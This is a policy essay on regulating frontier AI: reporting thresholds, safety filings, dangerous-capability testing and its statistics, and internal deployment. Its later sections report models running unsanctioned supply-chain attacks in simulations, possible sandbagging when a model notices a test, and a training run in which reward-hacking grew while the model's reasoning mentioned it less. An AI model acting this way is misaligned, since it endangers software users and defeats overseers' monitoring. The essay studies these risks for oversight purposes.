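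The erosion has already affected a leading developer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. That total includes post-training, according to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The disclosure shows that a company can advance the frontier with models that California's law does not require it to report on. It does not establish that Mythos Preview escaped the law's definition, because, as one commenter in the discussion points out, "most" leaves room for the strongest models, such as Mythos, to have used more.

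Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models and had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, though, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

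Outsiders struggle to check whether a model's training computation exceeds the reporting threshold. Our World in Data reports that about half of the 1,102 AI models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no figure for training computation, and many of the gaps are for the newest leading models. SB 53 does not require companies to publish this figure. If a company concludes that a model is below the threshold, it files nothing, so the state cannot tell from filings that the model exists.

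However, a fixed compute threshold will cover more ordinary models over time, because training runs are still growing more than fourfold a year. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to either handle many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

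So a lawmaker who wants to keep covering a particular ability has to lower the threshold about sixfold a year, while one who wants to cover only the largest training runs has to raise it about fourfold a year, and no fixed threshold can do both. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, objected that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which sets the threshold at 10^25, would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is probably right if the threshold stays fixed and nothing else limits the bill. Raising the threshold would spare those companies, but it would also exempt more models like the Claude models that Kaplan described.

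### Other ways to decide who reports

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised lawmakers to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill. Several replacements for the measure are available.

The most direct criterion is a capability score. A law could cover any model that reaches a certain level on an index of test results or on a test of hacking. This would measure what lawmakers care about, and developers could not avoid it by training more efficiently. But a model can't be tested until it exists, so a score cannot give regulators advance notice of a training run. The score also depends on elicitation, meaning how well testers draw out what the model can do, and a company that wants to stay outside the law has a reason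 not to try very hard at this.

Pre-training loss, the average error in predicting text, is available a little earlier. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pre-training methods lower the loss, so it reflects some of the progress that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of how to write code and solve science problems. Regulators would also need every company to measure loss on the same text.

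A law could instead cover companies by their size or by how much they spend on AI research. It would then apply to all of a covered company's models, including cheap ones and ones it never released. This suits leading developers, which build many models and move methods from one to the next. But a small company with a good idea could stay below the spending threshold, and a large one could argue for years about which of its costs are AI research. Revenue is a worse guide than spending, because a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing has almost no revenue. Under SB 53, it would escape the duties that apply only to large developers.

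Finally, a regulator could keep a list of companies or models that must report. It can change the list within weeks and base it on any evidence it likes. However, it can only list what it knows about, and companies can challenge each addition in court or lobby against it. A threshold based on the number of users has a similar problem, because a model has no outside users until it is released, and one deployed internally may never have any.

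The best fix for California's law is probably a modest change that would make a company that has trained any model above the line owe the same duties for its later models, including those below the line. The whistleblower rules already work this way. This change would not cover a new company that had only trained models below the line. The legislature conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day need a further law.

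### What covered developers file

The main document is the safety framework, in which a developer states which abilities would worry it, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is forming around published frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts following the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute defends the approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

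In California, a large developer's framework has to explain how the company:

- sets capability thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them
- reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased weights from theft
- responds to critical safety incidents
- manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

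The company chooses the thresholds. It must follow its own framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" limits how much these documents can reveal about an unforeseen capability. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Courts usually take "foreseeable" to mean what a careful company could have foreseen, so a risk can count even if the developer never considered it. But a danger that no careful company would have predicted is outside the definition, and so outside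 the assessments that the framework governs.

The definition also covers only certain kinds of conduct. Expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". A model that makes a human hacker ten times as effective might therefore pose no catastrophic risk under the statute, even if the hacker could do a billion dollars of damage with it.

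The second document is the transparency report, which is due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Most of its required contents are basic: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can black out trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. Developers often publish far more, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, but a regulator cannot rely on them to do so.

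The EU comes closer to having a register of models. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk. Their developers must keep technical documentation, including details of training methods and computation, and provide it to the AI Office on request. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also send the AI Office their frameworks and a report on each model.

### A proposal to share risks before they cause harm

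*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much fuller exchange of information, to address a gap in existing records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI systems in use, but did not track anticipated risks, vulnerabilities or near misses. A regulator who relies only on reports of harm learns of a danger after it has hurt someone, so the paper proposes that developers report what they expect as well as what has happened.

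Only governments would receive information about development, such as the design, data, computation and objectives of current and upcoming training runs, and the uses a company anticipates. Information about risks and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. It would include evaluation results, incidents, near misses and any evidence of a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to find new software flaws or copy itself. For biology, the paper suggests that developers also report how they would handle an unforeseen dangerous capability that appeared only after release.

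Only developers that shared information would receive any from the others. This would give companies a reason to join and stop competitors from taking information without sharing their own. The paper also suggests hiding a reporting company's name from other developers and offering the company a safe harbour from legal liability for what it reports.

Current law requires much less than the proposal. Under SB 53, California receives summaries of risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, but developers don't have to tell the state about upcoming training runs or near misses. The closest item to anticipated applications is the "intended uses" entry in the transparency report, which companies write for the public. State officials can pass incident reports to other parts of government, but the law doesn't set up a channel for warning other developers. The EU's requirements for early notice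 and technical documentation are closer to the proposal, at least on training.

Some of the gap is justified. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a duty to disclose test results may deter companies from testing rigorously, and that criminals could exploit any reports they obtained. They say that a government body needs strong information security, technical skill, legal authority and independence before it can receive the reports, and that developing these will take significant time and talent. They also leave open whether developers should report at fixed dates or when a model reaches some level of ability. The choice matters for unforeseen capabilities because a report on a fixed date can be months late, while a trigger based on ability works only if someone has noticed the ability.

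### What an official has when a capability comes as a surprise

Suppose a company releases a model in January, and in March a customer finds that the model can break into the control systems of water plants. An official in California can look up whom to call, what the company promised to do about such findings, and what its January assessments concluded. If the company never tested for attacks of this kind, the summary of those assessments may show that too. The filings give the official a baseline to compare the new finding against, and they can save days in an urgent response. Someone still has to check whether the January assessments were honest.

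But the official would not have learned of the customer's discovery from these filings. A new transparency report is due only when the company releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one, and this model has not changed. The discovery is not a critical safety incident either, since nobody has used it to cause harm. Companies that signed the EU's code have agreed to update a model's report when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, so European officials might hear about the discovery from the company. In California, the company could wait until its next summary of internal risks, and that summary need not mention what a customer found.

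## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

The official in California would have had a better chance of knowing about the water-plant attacks in January if someone had tested the model for them before release. Developers, government institutes and specialist companies now run such tests on leading models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should test both what harm a model can do and how inclined it is to do it. Its 21 authors, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and elsewhere, wanted the results to guide decisions about training, release and security, and to keep policymakers informed.

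### From a feared harm to a score

A capability evaluation usually has six steps:

1. Testers describe a path to harm: who would use the model, what they would want, and where the model's help would matter.
2. They choose tasks that stand in for the harmful act, since they can't attack a real company or grow a real pathogen.
3. They elicit the best performance they can from the model.
4. They compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which new duties or safeguards apply.
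5. They leave a safety margin, so that a model sets off the alarm before it reaches the threshold.
6. They report the result to whoever decides what happens to the model.

In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute published a good example of testing for dangerous capabilities, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The harm it considers begins when an attacker who already has access to a company's network tells the model to take over the rest of it.

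The institute used two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the institute's expert-level challenges, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Each challenge tests one skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to combine many, so the institute also built a cyber range, a practice network for attacks, called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, starting with looking around, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

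To get the model's best performance, the testers gave it network access, told it explicitly to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit, so its score is a lower bound on what a better-funded attacker could achieve with it.

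The institute doesn't set capability thresholds, so the fourth step falls to developers and regulators. It concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help. It could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the range had no security staff and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result would therefore cross a threshold written for weakly defended networks, but it would not show whether the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level, which requires attacks on well-defended targets and which OpenAI later could not rule out for Astra.

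Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a range built around operational technology, the computers that run physical machinery. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way, so the test offers little reassurance to factories and power stations and showed very little about how well the model could attack their machinery.

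The institute's figures show how a safety margin could work, though its report doesn't mention one. If a government wanted advance warning of models that could finish all 32 steps, it could set the warning threshold at 16. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, would have reached that threshold two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Biology requires a different kind of test from hacking because much of the danger is that a model could help a person cause harm. In a human uplift study, one group of volunteers attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure with the model's help, and another group attempts it without. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helped. These studies take longer than hacking tests and need more people, so developers also use written questions about laboratory work, which are cheaper but less like the real task.

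### Who runs the tests

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation in the British government's science and technology department. It has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning them in a chat window, then with capture-the-flag challenges, and now with practice networks. It sometimes tests models before release, as it did with GPT-6 Astra.

Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It also tests foreign models. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The centre could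 run DeepSeek's models without asking the company because DeepSeek publishes their weights. To test an unreleased closed model, testers need the developer's consent unless a law gives them a right of access.

Developers run most of the tests themselves and hire outsiders for some. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, compares what companies disclose about these tests. One company's entry lists capture-the-flag challenges in several fields, five practice networks of "light-to-medium difficulty", and an assessment by an outside firm, Pattern Labs, of skills such as evading detection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate subsections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation.

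Developers know their models best and can test them earliest, but they have a financial interest in the results. Government institutes can compare several companies' models on the same secret tasks, and may be able to draw on classified knowledge of real attackers. Specialist testing firms can be more independent than developers, although a firm that depends on a few large clients has a reason to avoid upsetting them.

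### Testing early enough

It is best to discover a dangerous capability before it is fully developed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to checking throughout a model's life whether it has reached the company's capability thresholds. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, holds a copy of another developer's framework, which sets "trigger points" during development and use for both lighter and full evaluations. That framework also commits the developer to estimating when its models may reach higher levels of risk.

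Tests for precursor skills can give early warning of a dangerous capability, but only if the safety margin is wide enough to cover progress between tests. If ability doubles every d months and tests are t months apart, it grows between them by a factor of:

M = 2^(t/d)

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder. At that pace, ability grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. A company that tests every six months should set its warning threshold at less than half the level it considers dangerous. Even that threshold would have been too high for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were well above the trend.

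Testing at fixed time intervals also works less well during a large training run, when a model can change a great deal in a few weeks. At that stage, it makes more sense to test after a given amount of computation. Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that takes better training methods into account, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

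Testing a model frequently during training is expensive, and a half-trained model is hard to test well because it has not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools. Testers may therefore see little of what it will be able to do after post-training. A light test at each stage and a full test at the end is a reasonable compromise, provided that testers run the full test sooner if a light test gives a worrying result.

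### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

When a model fails a set of dangerous tasks, its developer usually concludes that it is safe to release. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this conclusion depends on assumptions that developers rarely state, and they name three for existing models.

Testers might be able to justify the claim that they have thought of every serious path to harm when the concern is misuse by people, since experts can try to think of whatever an attacker would think of. The claim is harder to justify when the attacker is a government with thousands of skilled staff, and harder still when a model acts on its own, because the model may notice methods that no human would.

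**The tasks are good stand-ins.** A model that fails the test must also be unable to do the real task, so the test should be easier than the real task. The Last Ones meets this requirement for one kind of attack, since a model that cannot take over a network without defenders is unlikely to take over the same network with them. But a model that failed could still be very good at tricking employees into giving up their passwords, which is another way into a company. Regulators often want a single test that can both rule out and prove danger, but one test usually can't do both. The lack of defenders in The Last Ones makes it a poor way to prove danger, because a model that takes over an undefended network may fail against a defended one.

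A test can miss a dangerous capability if the testers do not bring out the model's full ability. When testing for misuse, they can avoid much of this problem by giving themselves more than any attacker will have. They can test a version without safety training, or train the model further on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. If the model still fails, a member of the public using it will probably fail too. This advantage disappears for an open-weight model, because attackers can also retrain it and have years to do so. For a model that might cause harm on its own, testers need to know the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that testers have reached it.

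Predictions about future models require seven assumptions, and the events of 2026 bear on several of them.

| Assumption about future models | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered every path to harm open to the next models | Poorly for models acting alone, since nobody can predict when they will find new methods |
| The tasks measure the precursor skill | Testers can check this on current models |
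| The dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursor | Plausible for hacking, where each stage builds on the last, but unproven in general |
| Testers bring out the precursor skill in full | Doubtful: OpenAI tripled a model's score on a set of puzzles by changing two settings |
| The precursor appears long enough before the danger | Doubtful: one model never took over the AI Security Institute's hardest network, and a later one did so in every run it completed |
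| Testers track everything that makes models stronger | Feasible if developers report it honestly, but they keep their best methods secret |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | The record is short, and several forecasts in 2026 were too slow |

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. Development of high-risk systems would stop unless the assumptions held "with very high probability". They acknowledge that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for models that act autonomously, so adopting the whole proposal would probably mean halting frontier development. Supporters of a halt may welcome that, but regulators who oppose one can still require developers to state their assumptions, which takes little effort and shows officials what to question. Google has taken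 a step in this direction by including a "Key assumptions" subsection in its report on Gemini 4 Argon, as part of the assessment of whether people could lose control of the model.

### Searching for hazards that nobody has listed

For unforeseen capabilities, the most important assumption is that testers have thought of everything, and it is also the hardest to satisfy. A test can reveal only a hazard that somebody thought to test for. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the company's framework covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. The framework also takes an exploratory approach to misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Google chose the four areas because early research suggested that severe risks were most likely there. This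 is a sensible use of a limited budget, but a dangerous capability in another field could go unnoticed.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of trouble. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in this reasoning. This skill matters for safety, but nobody knew about it when the model came out because the test for it did not yet exist.

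Testers have several ways to find capabilities that are not on their lists. The oldest is to have experts explore a model without a fixed script. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it asked more than 50 specialists in fields such as chemistry, security and biology to do this. One of them connected the model to a search engine for scientific papers and to tools for finding and buying chemicals. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the model and tools together found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug, and that the same procedure could in principle find substitutes for dangerous compounds. Questions about chemistry alone would not have revealed this ability, because it depended on the tools. But experts are expensive, they tend to look in their own fields, and in a few weeks they cannot try as many things as millions of users will.

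Testers can also set a goal and leave the method open. The AI Security Institute did this with a practice network, or range, called Zero Energy. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experts had reviewed the network's security design, and the builders did not deliberately plant a way in. The institute's summary, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), reports that both models took over the network by routes the testers had not placed there. Testers could therefore learn about weaknesses they had missed, whereas an ordinary range tests whether a model can find weaknesses they already know about.

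Automation allows a much broader search. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), Lu, Hu and Clune had one model generate tasks, give them to another model and grade the answers. The system produced thousands of different tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of areas of strength and weakness. This method is inexpensive and can test fields that no expert would think of. However, it can only find capabilities that the first model can generate tasks for, and that model may be unable to grade answers better than its own.

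The AI Security Institute also uses automation to search for harmful behaviour. After several AI systems attacked real outside targets during hacking evaluations, the institute wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, so that nothing the tested model does reaches a real computer. The testers asked Astra only to complete a hacking evaluation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that in 29.2% of simulations it carried out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that others rely on. Astra invented fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol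 and GPT-5.5 carried out supply-chain attacks less often.

The testers learned this before Astra's public release, as a regulator would hope. Automated search let them measure the hazard quickly, but they knew to look for it because of earlier accidents in which other models had done the same thing to real targets.

Nobody can count the hazards that remain, but a method by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good can estimate how often further searching will turn up something new. If testers have run n sessions and seen f kinds of surprising behaviour exactly once, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind is about:

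f / n

If experts run 2,000 sessions and record 40 kinds of surprise, 10 of them only once, the chance of finding a new kind in the next session is about 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%. If a report covered only a few dozen sessions and a third of its surprises had turned up only once, an official would know that the search had ended too early. The estimate applies only to more searching of the same kind, not to what a different group of experts or a new tool might find. Even so, developers could publish the number of sessions and the number of kinds seen only once with almost no extra work.

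### What a thousand clean runs can prove

Tests can miss dangerous behaviour that is rare. If a model deletes a customer's files once in 10,000 jobs, for example, testers who run it 100 times will almost certainly not see it happen. Testers can use statistics to work out how much reassurance a clean record provides.

Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no dangerous act in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

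(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, taking logarithms of both sides gives approximately np = 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So:

p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 test runs show no dangerous act, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, a million runs in real use would produce about 3,000 dangerous acts.

| Test runs without a dangerous act | Highest rate still plausible | Acts at that rate in a million runs |
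|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Long tasks cost too much to run three million times, as the last row requires. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that the model's quickest run on Zero Energy cost $50 in computing. At that price, three million runs would cost $150 million.

The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If customers give the model jobs that no tester tried, or attackers search for the one request in a million that works, the real rate can be far higher than 3/n. Testers are more likely to find the behaviour if they concentrate on the situations most likely to produce it, as the AI Security Institute did with its simulations, but they can't then estimate from those tests how often it would occur in ordinary use.

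Small samples are also a problem when a model succeeds. Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts at The Last Ones are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. In May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), which is consistent with a rate from 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap too much for the attempts alone to show that the newer version was better. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and this is stronger evidence of improvement.

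Researchers can use a small sample of requests to forecast a model's rare behaviour across a much larger number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can calculate that a request has, for instance, a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a particular dangerous answer, without waiting for the model to give it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to many requests and looks at the riskiest ones. The highest probability rises in a regular pattern as the sample grows, so the researchers fitted a curve to the rise and extended it to much larger numbers of requests. Their forecasts covered behaviour such as explaining how to make dangerous chemicals or seeking power, and worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as the researchers had tested.

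With this method, a developer that tested 10,000 requests could make a useful forecast about 10 million. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which outsiders often lack. It also requires a clear description of the behaviour, so it can't help with dangers that nobody has described. And it assumes that the tested requests are a fair sample of future ones. Regulators should still ask for such forecasts, because almost any affordable test looks useless if judged by the rule of three alone.

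### When good tests wear out

A test stops being useful for comparing models once they all get full marks. Researchers call such a test saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks on which Mythos Preview had reached the top stage for only about half of the flaws. The AI Security Institute has gone through three practice networks in eight months:

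| Practice network | Design | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company with weak defences | April: Mythos Preview, 3 of 10. May: a newer version, 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Includes operational technology | April: no model finished. May: the newer Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security and no planted way in | December: GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

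According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026), the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and Thesis9 notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start. But 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions, at 95% confidence.

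A saturated test is still good evidence that a model is dangerous, but it can't show how far the model's capabilities exceed what the test requires, or whether the next model is more dangerous. Testers can learn somewhat more from it by recording time and cost. A model that takes over Zero Energy in one hour for $5 would be a greater threat than one that needs five hours and $50, even though both would get full marks. Eventually, though, the institute will need test networks with people defending them. It said in April that it planned to build some with active monitoring and real-time response. Each new network will take longer to build than the last, while models improve faster.

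### Scores and real work

Models that score well on benchmarks do not always do useful work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design and short research articles, and marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which included newer models, found in November that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on these tasks, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

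Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks can mislead. Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and they compare models with older models more often than with people. Developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the tests. Some benchmarks are also badly made. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

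Epoch AI recounts that some sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating its warnings about Mythos Preview, pointing out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. But models with similar scores can have different abilities, so the scores alone could not show whether Anthropic had exaggerated.

Tests of dangerous capabilities do not necessarily overstate what models can do. In Epoch AI's research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Hacking also requires judgement, but it is much more like a benchmark than an essay, because an attacker knows at once whether a program has broken in and can try again if it hasn't. Designing a new pathogen is closer to the research tasks because the results are slow and hard to interpret, so a high score on written biology questions may well overstate the danger.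 For each hazard, officials should ask how quickly a criminal would find out whether the model's work was any good.

### Models that notice the test

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested because test scenarios look artificial. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would with a customer, or perform below its ability if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Either way, the tester gets a reassuring result that will not hold in real use. The weapons assessment in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a subsection on this problem, titled "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

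Testers can partly address the risk that a model recognises a test and holds back. They can make scenarios more realistic, compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, and train it further on the tested task, which makes holding back harder. They can also read its written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test.

Reading a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning stays informative, and a developer can accidentally make it less so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage cheating (getting a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written thoughts. In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google reports that words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in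 the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of its cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the thoughts, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any product, and the model still mentioned most of its cheating. But a tester who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. Regulators should ask developers whether any training penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning, and treat the reasoning as weaker evidence if it did. Companies can answer from their own records if they have noticed the mistake.

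### What to believe when a model passes

A failed safety test is much easier to interpret than a passed one. If GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a network in 12 out of 12 attempts, a regulator knows that it can do so under those conditions. The regulator still has to work out how far those conditions differ from real life.

When a model shows no dangerous capability in testing, the result shows only that these testers, with their tools and budget, could not get it to do these tasks in the number of attempts they made. Barnett and Thiergart hold that nobody should infer more than that without justified assumptions, but this is too strict for everyday decisions. Suppose three independent teams have a version without safeguards, ample computing and permission to retrain the model, and all fail to get it past the first stages of a simple attack. An official can then reasonably conclude that ordinary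 criminals will not soon manage a difficult attack with it. The official could conclude almost nothing from ten attempts by the developer with default settings.

The report of a passed test should therefore include the details needed to tell these cases apart: the path to harm, the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and token budget, whether the score was still rising at the limit, and how the result compares with the threshold and the margin. It should also have an expiry date, because new tools and techniques can make an old model stronger. The formula for the safety margin gives a rough estimate of when a new test is due. If a model scores a third of the threshold and its abilities double every 4.7 months, it could reach the threshold in about seven and a half months. That is the pace of progress across new models, and an existing model will usually improve more slowly, so requiring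 a new test within that time would be cautious.

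## Seeing what happens inside AI companies

Outside testers often get a model shortly before its release, and by then the company's staff may have been working with it for weeks. Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely in-house during the later stages of its development. Some models never leave the company. Regulators who track only releases therefore learn of the most capable models late or never.

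### Why new abilities appear inside first

A company can use a model internally as soon as it is useful, whereas a public release has to wait for safety training, filters and a finished product. Internal versions also tend to have fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. Companies accept the risk because the users are employees. A company may also let such a model read its private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. The same model can therefore do more harm inside the company than outside it, through its own errors, a careless instruction or a malicious employee.

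Companies have good commercial reasons to use their best models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. A company that keeps such a model to itself gains an advantage over its competitors and has no deadline for releasing it.

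When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Regulators get this information without having to ask the company. Internal use produces none of it, so regulators know only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with the American drug industry, where companies must submit detailed trial plans to the regulator before they begin testing.

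### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper examined the rules in the EU, California and New York as they stood in January 2026, along with a federal bill. All were meant to address risks most likely to arise inside companies, such as people losing control of a model, but each had gaps in its coverage of internal use.

**It is often unclear whether AI rules cover models used only inside the company that built them.** The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that a company places "on the market", which seems to leave out models used only in-house. However, an explanatory passage in the Act counts a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes "own use". On this reading, most in-house models would be covered, because staff have to connect a model to tools and data before it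 can do much work. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that this exemption should not cover a model that speeds up commercial development, but the boundaries of these rules are still untested.

Laws in California and New York explicitly cover internal use. A large developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. It could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on the results, so each company can decide when the duty begins.

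**Assessments describe a model at one moment, but in-house models keep changing.** A company has to keep a public product fairly stable for its customers, but it can retrain an in-house model every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several versions. To deal with this, the EU's code of practice requires a new assessment after a material change, such as access to additional tools. California and New York require regular summaries and let each company set its own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures.

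In all three places, the company judges whether a change is large enough to matter. Suppose engineers make 60 small changes to a model over three months, and each makes it 1% better at finding software flaws. The model ends up about 80% better, although the company could honestly describe every change as minor.

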